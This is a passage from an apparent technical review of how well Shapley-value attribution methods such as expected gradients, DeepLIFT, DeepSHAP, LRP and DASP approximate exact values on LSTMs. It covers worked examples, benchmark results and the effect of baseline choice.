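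As an example of current practice, Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026, *ML-IAM v1.0*) trained an LSTM to imitate the large economic models that project energy use and emissions under different policies. The LSTM reads windows of three consecutive time steps, with 42 numerical inputs per step, such as the carbon price and population, and predicts nine quantities. To find out which inputs it relies on, they computed expected gradients for 500 windows, using 200 other windows as the background. They took 400 samples per explained window, which makes 200,000 gradients for each predicted quantity. After summing each input's values over the three time steps, they found that the carbon price had the largest influence on predicted carbon dioxide emissions.

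The study presents these results as SHAP values, next to exact ones for a tree-based model. Exact interventional values for the LSTM's 42 inputs would require evaluating $2^{42}$ (about 4.4 trillion) coalitions, each with 200 background windows, so the study had to approximate them. But 400 gradients take about as much arithmetic as 20 to 30 random orderings of the 42 inputs. Those orderings would give unbiased but noisier values, which the study could have used to check its averages over 500 windows.

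Some of the LSTM's most important inputs were flags for missing data. These flags are always either on or off, but the straight path passes through every value in between, so their attributions depend on how the network responds to inputs that never occur. Shin and colleagues caution that the attributions can also change with the choice of background windows, and they call the patterns suggestive.

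### DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP

DeepLIFT, by Shrikumar and colleagues, avoids the integral by comparing two runs, one on the input and one on the baseline. It then goes backwards through the network as backpropagation does, but under its Rescale rule it replaces the derivative of each nonlinearity with the average slope between the two runs. Let $z_t$ be the number that enters a ReLU and $h_t$ the number that leaves it, with bars for the baseline run. The slope is

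$$m_t=\frac{h_t-\bar h_t}{z_t-\bar z_t}.$$

*Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) shows that the results equal $x_i-x'_i$ times a gradient computed with these slopes.

In the three-event network, $z_t$ is $(\tfrac12,1,\tfrac32)$ on the input and $-\tfrac12$ at every step on the baseline, where the state stays at 0. The slopes are therefore $\tfrac12$, $\tfrac23$ and $\tfrac34$. The effect of event 3 passes through one ReLU, that of event 2 through two and that of event 1 through all three:

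$$\phi_3=\tfrac34,\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac34\cdot\tfrac23=\tfrac12,\qquad \phi_1=\tfrac34\cdot\tfrac23\cdot\tfrac12=\tfrac14 .$$

These are the exact Shapley values, computed with two runs and one backward pass, but the match is a coincidence. If each step subtracts $1/4$ instead of $1/2$, the Rescale rule gives only approximate Shapley values.

| Method | Each step subtracts 1/2 | Each step subtracts 1/4 |
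|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley values | (0.250, 0.500, 0.750) | (0.542, 0.792, 0.917) |
| Gradient times input | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| Integrated gradients | (0.500, 0.500, 0.500) | (0.750, 0.750, 0.750) |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule | (0.250, 0.500, 0.750) | (0.579, 0.771, 0.900) |

The Rescale rule does well here because it accounts for the ReLUs one at a time. An early event's effect passes through more ReLUs and shrinks at each one.

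However, its results depend on how a network computes its output, not just on what the output is. Consider

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)-1-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\bigr)\quad\text{and}\quad\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\bigr).$$

These two networks give the same output for every input. For the input $(3,1)$ and a baseline of zero, the Rescale rule gives $(1.5,-0.5)$ for the first and $(2,-1)$ for the second. Only the first result equals the Shapley values, which are the same for both networks because they depend only on outputs. Sundararajan and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to the chain rule, which holds for derivatives but not for average slopes.

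Lundberg and Lee proposed DeepSHAP, which connects DeepLIFT to the Shapley value. It divides the network into small components, finds the Shapley values of each component's inputs, and combines them backwards with the chain rule. A ReLU's only input gets the whole change, so for ReLUs this is the Rescale rule. For a component with several inputs, such as one that outputs the largest of them, DeepSHAP treats dividing the change among the inputs as a small game. But exact values for the components don't combine into exact values for the network. In the right-hand column of the table, the shares are exact for every addition and every ReLU, but the result for event 1 is still off by 0.037.

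DeepSHAP usually repeats the calculation for many background sequences and averages the results. Each sequence requires two runs of the network and a backward pass, or less computation if DeepSHAP stores the background runs. Because of the averaging, DeepSHAP divides up the difference between the output and the average output, as expected gradients does, so Koenen and Wright (2024) group the two methods together in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT instead divide up the difference from one chosen reference. Koenen and Wright attribute much of the disagreement between explanation methods to such differences in what the methods divide up, rather than to differences in quality.

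### The problem of gate products

An LSTM multiplies a gate by a signal, for instance the input gate by the candidate content. The Rescale rule doesn't cover this case, because a product of two changing numbers has no single slope. Using the ordinary derivative for the product counts the joint effect twice. Ancona and colleagues use the function $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-1)\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$ to show that DeepLIFT can lose efficiency. For the input $(2,1)$ and a zero baseline, the output is 1, but each input gets a value of 1, for a total of 2. They also report that DeepLIFT failed to give meaningful results for LSTMs.

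A product is simple enough to divide exactly. If the gate goes from $\bar g$ to $g$ and the signal from $\bar s$ to $s$, their Shapley values in the game between the two are

$$\phi_g=(g-\bar g)\,\frac{s+\bar s}{2},\qquad \phi_s=(s-\bar s)\,\frac{g+\bar g}{2},$$

which add up to $gs-\bar g\bar s$.

Other rules come from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), an older method that starts with the output and divides it backwards through the network. Each term in a weighted sum, including the bias, gets a share in proportion to its size. For ReLU networks, the basic version gives the same result as gradient times input. Arras and colleagues compare four rules for dividing a gate product's relevance between the gate and the signal. The table shows their results for a product of $0.9\times0.8=0.72$, where $z_g=2.2$ and $z_s=1.1$ are the inputs to the gate's sigmoid and the signal's tanh. The last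 line is the exact division if both inputs are 0 on the baseline, which makes the baseline gate 0.5 and the baseline signal 0.

| Rule | Gate's share | Gate | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-all | none | 0 | 0.72 |
| LRP-prop | $z_g/(z_g+z_s)$ | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| LRP-abs | $\lvert z_g\rvert/(\lvert z_g\rvert+\lvert z_s\rvert)$ | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| LRP-half | one half | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Shapley value of the product | formula above | 0.16 | 0.56 |

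LRP-all is based on the argument that a gate controls the flow of information but is not information itself. Arras and colleagues also derive it from a Taylor expansion around the nearest point where the product is zero. A sigmoid is never zero, so the product is zero only where $z_s=0$. The nearest such point leaves the gate unchanged, so the whole difference belongs to the signal. LRP-all matches the Shapley values when the gate has the same value on the input and the baseline. LRP-half matches them when both factors are zero on the baseline, which is impossible with a sigmoid gate.

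Arras and colleagues tested the rules on a sentiment LSTM by removing up to five words from each of 1,849 sentences, following each rule's ranking. LRP-all was among the best methods at finding the words that mattered, while the other three rules did little better than random removal. Because the test uses only the rankings, it doesn't measure how close the scores are to exact Shapley values.

The choice of rule matters most for the forget gate, where the two factors usually belong to different events. The signal is the old content of the memory cell, and the gate responds to the current event. Under LRP-all, and with no recurrent weights into the signals, an event's share of the final memory cell is whatever remains of the content it stored:

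$$\Bigl(\prod_{s>t}f_s\Bigr)\,i_t z_t .$$

LRP-all assigns zero relevance to an event that acts only by erasing old content. Suppose again that a password change adds 0.4 to a fraud score and a later identity check cancels it, this time by closing the forget gate completely. The memory cell is then empty, so LRP-all has no relevance to divide and gives both events zero. The exact Shapley values are $0.2$ and $-0.2$. The formula for products above gives these values, as do integrated gradients if the gate closes in proportion to the input. Gradient times input gives $0$ and $-0.4$.

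Arras and colleagues also propose changing the network to make it easier to explain. Their simplest variant has no gates, only $c_t=c_{t-1}+z_t$, where $z_t$ depends on the current event alone. The memory cell is then a sum of separate terms, so an event's exact baseline Shapley value for the cell is the change in that event's term when the baseline replaces the event. The tanh after the memory cell can still create interactions between events in the output.

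### Using these methods through a library

Integrated and expected gradients need only ordinary derivatives, which every deep-learning framework provides, so they work on an LSTM without special rules. DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP do need special rules. Ancona and colleagues show that a few lines of code can replace the derivative of each ReLU or tanh with an average slope, but note that rules for gates require a custom implementation. A framework may also run a whole LSTM layer as one precompiled operation, which leaves no separate tanh or product whose derivative a program could replace.

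The two best-known libraries for these methods are shap and Captum. One can check the DeepLIFT or DeepSHAP values they compute for an LSTM by comparing the sum of the values with $f(x)-f(x')$, or with the average of this difference over the background. A mismatch beyond rounding error means that the code mishandles some operation, most likely the gate products. A match is weaker evidence, since LRP-all and LRP-half can have the same total but divide it quite differently.

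### Passing a distribution of coalitions through the network

Deep Approximate Shapley Propagation (DASP), from Ancona and colleagues, uses the network's weights in another way. It keeps the Shapley value as its target and tries to calculate averages over coalitions without running any of them. Like stratified SVARM, it works with separate averages for each coalition size:

$$\phi_i=\frac1n\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\Bigl(\mathbb{E}_{|S|=k}\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})\bigr]-\mathbb{E}_{|S|=k}\bigl[v(S)\bigr]\Bigr),$$

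where $S$ is a random coalition of size $k$ without player $i$. An earlier method for weighted voting games used the same idea.

For a feedforward network with a zero baseline, DASP estimates these averages as follows.

1. Each unit in the first layer receives a weighted sum of the inputs in the coalition. If the coalition is random, so is the sum, and it is approximately normal. For $k$ out of $N$ inputs whose weighted values have mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the sum has mean $k\mu$ and variance $k\sigma^2\frac{N-k}{N-1}$.
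2. Each later layer converts the means and variances of its inputs into those of its outputs. There are formulas for this for linear layers, ReLUs and pooling.
3. The mean at the output is the estimated average over all coalitions of size $k$. A second pass with player $i$ present gives the other average.

DASP takes on the order of $n^2$ passes for all players, each with about twice the arithmetic of an ordinary run. Using fewer coalition sizes reduces the number of passes. On a network with 18 inputs, small enough for the exact values to be computed by enumeration, DASP was closer to those values than the gradient-based methods were. Sampling needed many more evaluations to become more accurate than DASP, but it eventually does, because more computation cannot remove the error of DASP's normal approximation.

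Ancona and colleagues tested DASP only on feedforward networks. They expected that it could be extended to recurrent networks, given a way to pass distributions through recurrent layers. For a weighted automaton, the polynomial method already gives the exact average over coalitions of each size, because the updates are linear.

With a nonlinearity, every step introduces error. If each event in the three-event network is present with probability $1/2$ and only means and variances are passed from one state to the next, the estimated average output is 0.46, while the exact average is 0.50. The main source of this error is the first state, which is either 0 or $1/2$ and is therefore poorly described by a normal distribution. In a longer sequence, such errors can build up over more steps. DASP also treats the units in a layer as independent. In an LSTM, a gate and its signal depend on the same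 events, so the average of their product is not the product of their averages. A recurrent version of DASP would therefore have to track how the units vary together.

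## How closely the approximations match exact values on recurrent networks

An approximation is accurate if it comes close to the exact Shapley values of the same game. Nobody can compute those values for long sequences and ordinary LSTMs, so most studies compare approximations with something else. These are the usual comparisons, from strongest to weakest.

1. Exact enumeration. Running every coalition reveals the error of every value, but only for about 25 players at most.
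2. Closed-form values. Linear models and weighted automata have formulas for their exact values at any length. A match shows that the code works, but not how well a method copes with interactions that the model lacks.
3. A long sampling run. Averaging many random orderings gives a reference close to the exact values. The reference has some sampling error, and it can't reveal a mistake that both runs share.
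4. Tasks with a known answer. Researchers plant a signal in the data and check whether the explanation finds it. This measures the error only if the planted answer equals the network's exact Shapley values, and it often doesn't.
5. Agreement between methods. Two methods that agree may share the same error. If they disagree and both are meant to estimate the same game, at least one of them is wrong.

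### Twelve cells and a linear forecaster

Zhao and colleagues ran the strongest kind of test on the 12-cell forecasting problem mentioned earlier, comparing estimated cell values with the exact ones. They computed the estimates from antithetic pairs of orderings. The target was the average of one feature at two neighboring time steps, plus noise, so only two of the 12 cells carried any signal.

The two rankings of the cells had a Kendall correlation of 0.91. This measure is the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. Twelve cells form 66 pairs, so 0.91 means the rankings agreed on 63 pairs and disagreed on three. A ranking that placed the two signal cells correctly and ordered the other ten at random would score about 0.32 on average, so sampling also ordered most of the tiny values correctly. Another estimator, which considers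 only coalitions of cells that a graph marks as related, scored 0.55, with 15 pairs in the wrong order.

A rank correlation doesn't measure the size of the errors. Zhao and colleagues also computed the average time step, weighted by the size of the values, and got 2.54 from both the exact and the sampled values. They don't name the type of network they tested, although their other synthetic tests use an LSTM with 32 units. The test is good evidence that the sampling code estimates the right quantity, but weaker evidence of how accurate sampling is on LSTMs, because sampling error depends on how the inputs interact in the network.

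The closed-form test used the linear forecaster DLinear, with the forecast as the output of the game. A cell's exact Shapley value is its coefficient times its difference from the baseline. The sampled values matched this formula on three real data sets, with a correlation of 1.00. But a single random ordering would have matched it too, since in a linear model a cell adds the same amount to every coalition. The test can therefore catch a programming mistake, such as crediting the wrong cell, but it can't measure sampling error. A weighted automaton would be a harder test because its events interact.

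### A long sampling run as the reference

For trained LSTMs with inputs of realistic size, Zhao and colleagues used the average of 128 antithetic pairs as the reference. The three data sets contain weather measurements, readings from an electricity transformer and currency exchange rates, all in windows of 24 time steps. The table gives the relative root-mean-square error of the LSTMs' cell values. An antithetic pair takes as much computation as two independent orderings, so each column for pairs is next to the column for twice as many independent orderings.

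| Data set | 1 pair | 2 independent | 32 pairs | 64 independent | 64 pairs | 128 independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | 0.224 | 0.601 | 0.042 | 0.107 | 0.034 | 0.074 |
| Electricity transformer | 0.064 | 0.361 | 0.013 | 0.052 | 0.010 | 0.038 |
| Exchange rates | 0.238 | 0.600 | 0.049 | 0.096 | 0.037 | 0.078 |

A weather window has 336 cells, so one ordering takes 337 model evaluations and 32 pairs of orderings take $64\times337=21{,}568$. At the earlier speed of about 200,000 evaluations per second, this takes about a tenth of a second per window. The network produces all 24 hourly forecasts in a single run, so the same evaluations explain all of them. Each error in the table combines many cells, and the estimate for a cell with a small Shapley value can be off by far more than 5% of that value.

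The reference is also an estimate, and some of the error in the table comes from it. If a single pair has variance $\sigma^2$, the expected squared difference between an estimate from $m$ pairs and the reference is

$$\sigma^2\Bigl(\frac1m+\frac1{128}\Bigr).$$

For 32 pairs, the reference accounts for a fifth of this, so the distance from the exact values is about 11% smaller than in the table. For 64 pairs, it is about 18% smaller.

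With $\sigma$ taken from the first column, the formula predicts errors of 0.044, 0.013 and 0.047 for 32 pairs, close to the measured errors of 0.042, 0.013 and 0.049. The estimates therefore behave like averages of independent noise. The measured errors would not reflect a contribution so rare that all 128 pairs missed it, so they can't rule out a network like the one that responds to a single coalition. If there are no such contributions, a relative error of 1% on the weather data would take about 500 pairs, or 337,000 evaluations per window.

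Independent orderings had two to four times the error of 32 antithetic pairs for the same number of evaluations. Since the error falls as the inverse square root of the sample size, they would need roughly four to sixteen times as many evaluations to match the pairs' accuracy. Some of the pairs' advantage probably comes from explaining the squared error, because squaring adds interactions between two cells, which antithetic pairs handle exactly. The pairs might help less in a game that explains the forecast itself.

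Other networks can be much harder to explain. A Transformer trained on the exchange rates had a relative error of 1.75 with one pair and 0.36 with 32, about seven times the LSTM's error on the same data. Pairing barely helped. It is therefore worth repeating the estimate with new random orderings for each network rather than relying on a sample size that worked for another.

Averages over many cells and forecasts need fewer samples than individual cell values. With a single pair, the average time step that influenced each LSTM was within 0.2 steps of the reference. This is a lenient test because influence was spread fairly evenly over most of the windows. The LSTMs' averages were 12.5, 12.6 and 14.3, and a perfectly even spread would give 11.5. A stricter test is to compare the whole distribution of influence over time for the most important feature. With 32 pairs, less than 2.1% of the LSTMs'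 total influence was at the wrong time step.

### Planted signals

Zhao and colleagues also trained an LSTM on synthetic data with 24 time steps and eight features. The target depended only on feature 0 at steps 8 to 10 and feature 4 at steps 16 to 18, so the correct average positions are steps 9 and 17. They compared several Shapley methods and PAX-TS, which measures how much small local changes alter the forecast.

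| Method | Players | Ranked both features on top | Position for feature 0 | Position for feature 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three antithetic pairs | cells | yes | 9.4 | 16.4 |
| Graph-based estimator | cells | yes | 9.7 | 16.3 |
| PAX-TS | no game | yes | 9.4 | 15.2 |
| Whole-feature values | features | yes | none | none |
| WindowSHAP | windows | no ranking | none | none |
| GroupSegment-SHAP | groups over stretches of time | no | 13.0 | 11.5 |

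Three of the grouped methods missed the planted steps. Whole-feature values contain no information about time, and WindowSHAP's values contain none about features, so neither method could have found them. GroupSegment-SHAP could have found them, but the synthetic features came in two correlated blocks, and its groups did not separate the two features from the rest. A method can therefore miss the planted steps even when its values are exact for its own players.

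The cell-level positions are all slightly too close to the middle of the window. This is probably partly because the averages use absolute values, so sampling noise at irrelevant steps counts as influence.

Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020) ran an older and much larger benchmark, *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, in which none of the ten explanation methods clearly did better than a random ranking of the input cells for LSTMs. The methods included expected gradients, DeepSHAP and Shapley sampling. They created 70 synthetic data sets in which each input has 50 time steps of 50 features, or 2,500 cells. They added a constant to a block of informative cells in one class and subtracted it in the other, and trained several kinds of network on the data. To test an explanation, they replaced the cells it ranked highest with fresh random draws and measured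 how much the accuracy fell. Across all networks, the methods tended to find the right time steps but not the right features within them.

The Shapley estimates may still have been accurate, because a network does not have to use every informative cell. In the version with Gaussian noise, each informative cell has mean $+1$ in one class and $-1$ in the other, with a standard deviation of 1, so the sign of the average of ten such cells gives the right class 99.9% of the time. The data sets with large blocks have more than 875 informative cells. If an LSTM relies on a few dozen of them, its exact Shapley values will be near zero for the rest, and the benchmark will count those cells as missed. Replacing the few dozen may also have little effect if the network can use other cells instead.

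Ismail and colleagues improved the results by multiplying a score for each time step by a score for each feature. On one dataset, a convolutional network's plain gradients scored 0.399 for combined precision and recall with this correction, compared with 0.344 for DeepSHAP. The products don't sum to the network's output and aren't estimates of Shapley values, so the benchmark measures something other than closeness to exact values.

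Exact values can even look like the least accurate in such a test. Zhao and colleagues made two features into noisy copies of one signal and measured the pair's joint value, which is how much the forecast improves when both are added after everything else. When the copies had a correlation of 0.98, sampled cell values gave the pair 104% of its joint value. Removing one copy at a time gave 50%, because the model could still use the other copy. Treating whole features as players made enumeration possible, and the exact Shapley values gave the pair 347%. The efficiency property fixes only the total for all players, so the pair's share can be larger or smaller than its joint value.

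### Gradient methods against exact and nearly exact values

Ancona and colleagues measured how far the results of several gradient-based methods were from Shapley values on three networks. For the 18-input network described earlier, which rates the severity of Parkinson's disease, they computed exact values for 100 patients' records. The second network has two convolutional layers and searches DNA sequences of 200 letters for short patterns. They estimated its Shapley values using about 800,000 rounds of sampling for each of 50 sequences. The third is a convolutional network that recognizes handwritten digits in images of 784 pixels, and they used sampling for it too.

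On all three networks, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT had larger errors than DASP, which passes a distribution of coalitions through the network. DeepLIFT did best on the DNA network, where it used the Rescale rule in the convolutional layers and the RevealCancel rule in the final part. It was the most accurate backpropagation method there, but DASP and long sampling runs were more accurate. Ancona and colleagues left out DeepSHAP because it equals the Rescale rule when the only baseline is zero. They call the backpropagation methods "fast but coarse" approximations.

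None of the three networks was recurrent. They lack the gate products of an LSTM, so their errors may be a poor guide to an LSTM's. The relative accuracy of the sampling methods also varied between networks. On the digits, for instance, KernelSHAP was less accurate than random orderings.

Neither Ancona and colleagues nor Zhao and colleagues compared expected gradients or DeepSHAP with exact values on a trained LSTM, but such a test would take little computing time. With shared hidden states and one baseline, computing exact event values for a 24-step window takes about seven seconds on the card used earlier, so 100 windows would take about 12 minutes. With 100 background sequences instead of one baseline, they would take about 19 hours. Summing the cell values from expected gradients within each event would give numbers to compare with the exact event values, although part of any mismatch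 could come from the summing.

### Addition and subtraction with one memory cell

Arras and colleagues tested explanations on LSTMs that had learned simple arithmetic. Each event in the input sequence has two features. In most events, the first feature is a random number that the network should ignore and the second is 0. In two events, $a$ and $b$, the first is 0 and the second is a number the network should use, $n_a$ or $n_b$. The researchers trained 50 LSTMs to compute $n_a+n_b$ and another 50 to compute $n_a-n_b$, each with a single memory cell and 17 weights. The expected explanation assigns $n_a$ to event $a$, $n_b$ or $-n_b$ to event $b$, and zero to every other event.

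Gradient times input and LRP-all passed both tests, with correlations near 1 or $-1$ between the scores and the numbers. The other three LRP rules failed both. Occlusion, which replaces one event with zeros and records the change in the output, did well only on addition, where it gave events $a$ and $b$ 99.8% of the total score (ignoring signs), compared with only 25% on subtraction.

Occlusion's failure helps to show whether the expected explanation equals the exact Shapley values. Occlusion measures an event's marginal contribution to the coalition of all other events, which is one of the marginal contributions that its Shapley value averages. If a network treated every missing number as zero and otherwise computed the right answer, each event would add the same amount to every coalition, so occlusion, gradient times input and the exact values would all match the expected explanation. Occlusion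 did match it on addition, so the expected explanation is probably close to the exact values there.

On subtraction, zeroing the events that the networks should ignore changed their output considerably, so these events are not null players in the baseline game. The networks had never received an all-zero event, because every event in the training data had one nonzero number. Since the events are not null players, the explanation that the task suggests is probably not the exact one. Gradient times input and LRP-all gave that explanation, so they may be far from the networks' Shapley values.

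Even a network that subtracts perfectly can have different Shapley values from the expected ones, because the task doesn't define an output for a single number. Suppose that the network treats a lone number as the first of the two and outputs it unchanged. Then $v(\{a\})=n_a$, $v(\{b\})=n_b$ and $v(\{a,b\})=n_a-n_b$, so

$$\phi_a=\tfrac12n_a+\tfrac12(n_a-2n_b)=n_a-n_b,\qquad \phi_b=\tfrac12n_b-\tfrac12n_b=0.$$

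For the numbers 0.9 and 0.6, the exact values are $(0.3,0)$ and the expected explanation is $(0.9,-0.6)$.

Arras and colleagues caution that passing these tests does not make a method suitable for complex networks. LRP-all did worse when the LSTMs had more memory cells, possibly because the gates then stored some of the numbers. Something similar happened in another of their experiments, where an LSTM predicted the total reward of an agent collecting coins that pay only if it has already picked up a moneybag. The network stored the moneybag in a way that opened the input gate for later coins. LRP-all assigns no relevance to gates, so it assigned none to the moneybag. LRP-prop and LRP-half, which had failed the arithmetic tests, detected it. In a game that pays 1 for each coin after the moneybag and nothing without it, the moneybag's exact Shapley value is half the reward.

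### LSTMs with hand-set weights

When an explanation of a trained network is surprising, the explanation may be wrong, or the network may really behave that way. Hao (2020), in *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, avoided this ambiguity by setting the weights of four LSTMs by hand, so that every step of their computation was known. The tests covered occlusion, plain gradients, gradient times input, integrated gradients and LRP, but no Shapley estimator. However, some of the networks are simple enough that one can work out their exact Shapley values on paper.

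The simplest network classifies strings of a's and b's by whether they contain more a's than b's. Its memory cell goes up by 0.462 for each a and down by the same amount for each b, and the network's score is the tanh of the cell's final value. The baseline uses zero vectors, so a missing letter leaves the cell unchanged. For the string aab, the values are as follows.

| Method | First a | Second a | b | Sum |
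|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley values | 0.409 | 0.409 | −0.387 | 0.432 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.432 | 0.432 | −0.432 | 0.432 |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule | 0.432 | 0.432 | −0.432 | 0.432 |
| Gradient times input | 0.320 | 0.320 | −0.320 | 0.320 |

Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT are within about 12% of the exact values here. That is a good result for an LSTM, but this one has constant gates, and only the final tanh creates interactions. Hao expected scores of roughly equal size with opposite signs, which integrated gradients match slightly better than the exact values do in this test. LRP fails on strings such as ab because the final total is zero and it has nothing to divide among the inputs, whereas the exact values for ab are 0.432 and $-0.432$.

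Two other networks check whether a string contains ab, bc, cd or dc, possibly with other letters in between. One counts letters and pairs, and the other moves through the states of an automaton. Both classify every string correctly. For the string acb, Hao says the correct explanation is that a and b matter and c does not.

In the counting network, a missing letter affects only its own count, so the network accepts a coalition of acb exactly when it contains both a and b. If acceptance counts as 1 and rejection as 0, the exact Shapley values are $(\tfrac12,0,\tfrac12)$, as expected. In the other network, a zero vector resets the automaton to its starting state. If c is missing, the reset erases the a, so the network accepts only the full string, and the exact values are $(\tfrac13,\tfrac13,\tfrac13)$. The two networks agree on every real string, but their exact values differ because they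 handle missing letters differently. A method that gave c no credit in the second network would pass the known-answer test despite having the wrong Shapley values.

Hao also varied how strongly the counting network saturates. With the string accb, integrated gradients shifted credit from a to b as saturation increased, and gradient times input eventually assigned zero to every symbol. The exact values always divide the score equally between a and b, because neither has any effect without the other. At the highest saturation settings, where the score is 0.762, each gets 0.381.

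On the fourth network, which matches brackets, even integrated gradients gave only zeros. The attributions should add up to the change in the output, which was not always zero, so numerical error probably caused the zeros. The network switches so abruptly near the baseline that a sum over a limited number of points can miss the switch.

### Agreement between methods

In *Order in the Court*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021) compared explanations of a bidirectional LSTM on five language tasks, with 500 test inputs per task. The methods included expected gradients and DeepSHAP, which are both meant to approximate Shapley values averaged over baselines. If both were accurate for the same game, they would rank the words in nearly the same order.

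Their disagreement sets a lower limit on the error. When two rankings put a pair of words in opposite orders, one of them differs from the exact ranking. If they disagree on 39% of pairs, their error rates add up to at least 39%, so at least one method gets 19% or more of the pairs wrong. The last column of the table applies this argument to the measured correlations.

| Task | Kendall correlation | Pairs in opposite orders | Minimum error of the worse method |
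|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of sentences (SST-2) | 0.81 | 10% | 5% |
| Sentiment of film reviews (IMDb) | 0.70 | 15% | 7% |
| Inference between sentences (MNLI) | 0.40 | 30% | 15% |
| Duplicate questions (Quora) | 0.24 | 38% | 19% |
| Inference between sentences (SNLI) | 0.22 | 39% | 19% |

Many of these errors may involve words whose values are all close to zero, so their order hardly matters. There is no matching upper limit. Correlations between integrated gradients and expected gradients ranged from 0.65 to 0.97, but expected gradients are an average of integrated gradients, so both can be wrong in the same way.

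Neely and colleagues conclude that agreement between methods does not measure quality, partly because several different rankings may describe a network equally well. That is a fair objection for explanations in general, but once the game is specified, there is only one set of exact Shapley values. Agreement was much lower for DistilBERT, a small Transformer, than for the LSTM, with average correlations between methods of 0.11 and 0.43 (excluding closely related methods). *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022) tested DistilBERT with attention flow, which some researchers also regard as a Shapley value. Attention flow's correlation with expected gradients was 0.02 to 0.12.

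In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) found similar disagreement for an LSTM that sorts news articles by topic. They compared KernelSHAP with four gradient methods and LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs on altered inputs. For most pairs of methods, fewer than 10% of the top 11 words had the same position in both rankings. This measure is strict, since a random ranking of a typical 44-word text would match about 2% of positions. KernelSHAP's rank correlations with the other methods were between 0.2 and 0.4.

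Krishna and colleagues ran the sampling methods until the results stopped changing much, or with far more samples than earlier work recommends, so noise in KernelSHAP is probably not the main cause of the disagreement. But plain gradients and their smoothed version measure how sensitive the output is to each word, so nobody should expect them to match Shapley values. Of the 25 data scientists Krishna and colleagues interviewed, 21 had often seen explanation methods disagree in their own work.

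Later studies show that the results also depend on how the methods are compared. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2023), in *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods*, found that agreement on DistilBERT changed with the number of top words compared. They found the closest agreement between LIME and a version of SHAP, whereas Krishna and colleagues had found it among gradient methods.

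The choice of baseline also affects attributions. Koenen and Wright give the example of a feature with an average of 2 that adds its own value to the output. Its attribution averages 2 with a baseline of zero and 0 with a baseline equal to the average. Changing the baseline can therefore move the feature from the top of a ranking to the bottom, even though the two sets of attributions have a correlation of 1 across many inputs. On data about criminal defendants, they also found high correlations across inputs between methods whose rankings disagreed. The lower limits in the table therefore hold only if both methods used the same baselines. Neely and colleagues used a padding token, which normally fills out short texts, wherever a method needed a baseline.

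## How the definition of a removed input changes the exact answer

Zhao and colleagues used 32 antithetic pairs to estimate the Shapley values of their LSTMs' input cells to within about 5% of the values from a long sampling run. Both runs replaced removed cells with training averages. Replacing them with something else defines a different game with its own exact Shapley values. More sampling brings the estimates closer to the exact values for training averages, but it doesn't reduce the difference between those values and the exact values for another replacement.

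### Four games for one network

When the three-event network receives the input $(1,1,1)$ and the data are split equally between $(0,0,0)$ and $(1,1,1)$, the average of the data is $1/2$ at every step, which makes it a natural baseline. The network subtracts $1/2$ at each step, so an event of $1/2$ leaves the state unchanged. The state never reaches the ReLU's limit, and every real event adds $1/2$ regardless of the others.

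| Replacement for missing events | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 3/2 |
| Average of the data | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/2 |
| Interventional draws | 1/8 | 1/4 | 3/8 | 3/4 |
| Conditional draws | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 3/4 |

Half of the interventional draws come from $(1,1,1)$ and change nothing, so the values in that row are half of those in the first row. In the conditional game, a single kept event identifies the sequence as $(1,1,1)$, so the first event added raises the output from $3/4$ to $3/2$ and the others add nothing.

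The first two rows have the same sum, so the total can't be used to tell which baseline a program used. One antithetic pair gives the first row exactly. Compared with the second row, the same numbers have a relative root-mean-square error of 41%, which more sampling would not reduce.

The second and third rows differ although both use the same data, because running the network on an average input is not the same as averaging its outputs. In their benchmark, Papillon and colleagues replace each removed input with an expected value, run the classifier once, and compare each method with the exact Shapley values of its own game. They found that the choice of players mattered more than the choice of replacement. Using a generative model to fill in realistic values improved the explanations only when the model was accurate.

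### Sequences unlike the training data

In the example, the data contain only all zeros and all ones, but six of the eight coalitions produce inputs that mix zeros and ones, and training does not constrain the network's outputs on these. A second network, $h_t=\mathrm{ReLU}(h_{t-1}+x_t/2)$, also outputs 0 on $(0,0,0)$ and $3/2$ on $(1,1,1)$, so no test on the data could distinguish it from the first. With a baseline of zero, its exact values are $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ instead of $(\tfrac14,\tfrac12,\tfrac34)$, although the two networks have identical conditional values.

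In a recurrent network, an unrealistic event also affects later time steps. When the first network reads $(1,0,1)$, it receives an input of 0 while in state $1/2$, a combination that never occurs in the data. The third event is real, but the network is now in state 0 when it reads that event, whereas in the data the state before a third event of 1 is always 1. In an LSTM, a forget gate close to 1 can carry altered content to the end of the sequence. The gates also depend on the substitute event, which can therefore erase real content from earlier time steps, as the zero vectors did in one of Hao's hand-built networks.

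Such jumps are common. If events join in random order and the process stops at a random point, there is a one-in-three chance that one of two neighboring events is real and the other is replaced. A window of 24 events therefore switches between real and substitute values almost eight times on average. A substitute event can also be impossible on its own. Bento and colleagues use each feature's training average, so if flags encode the type of event, a missing event becomes partly a login and partly a transfer. *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (2026) describes this as a critical flaw of methods that mask parts of a time series, because the model's outputs on such inputs are unreliable.

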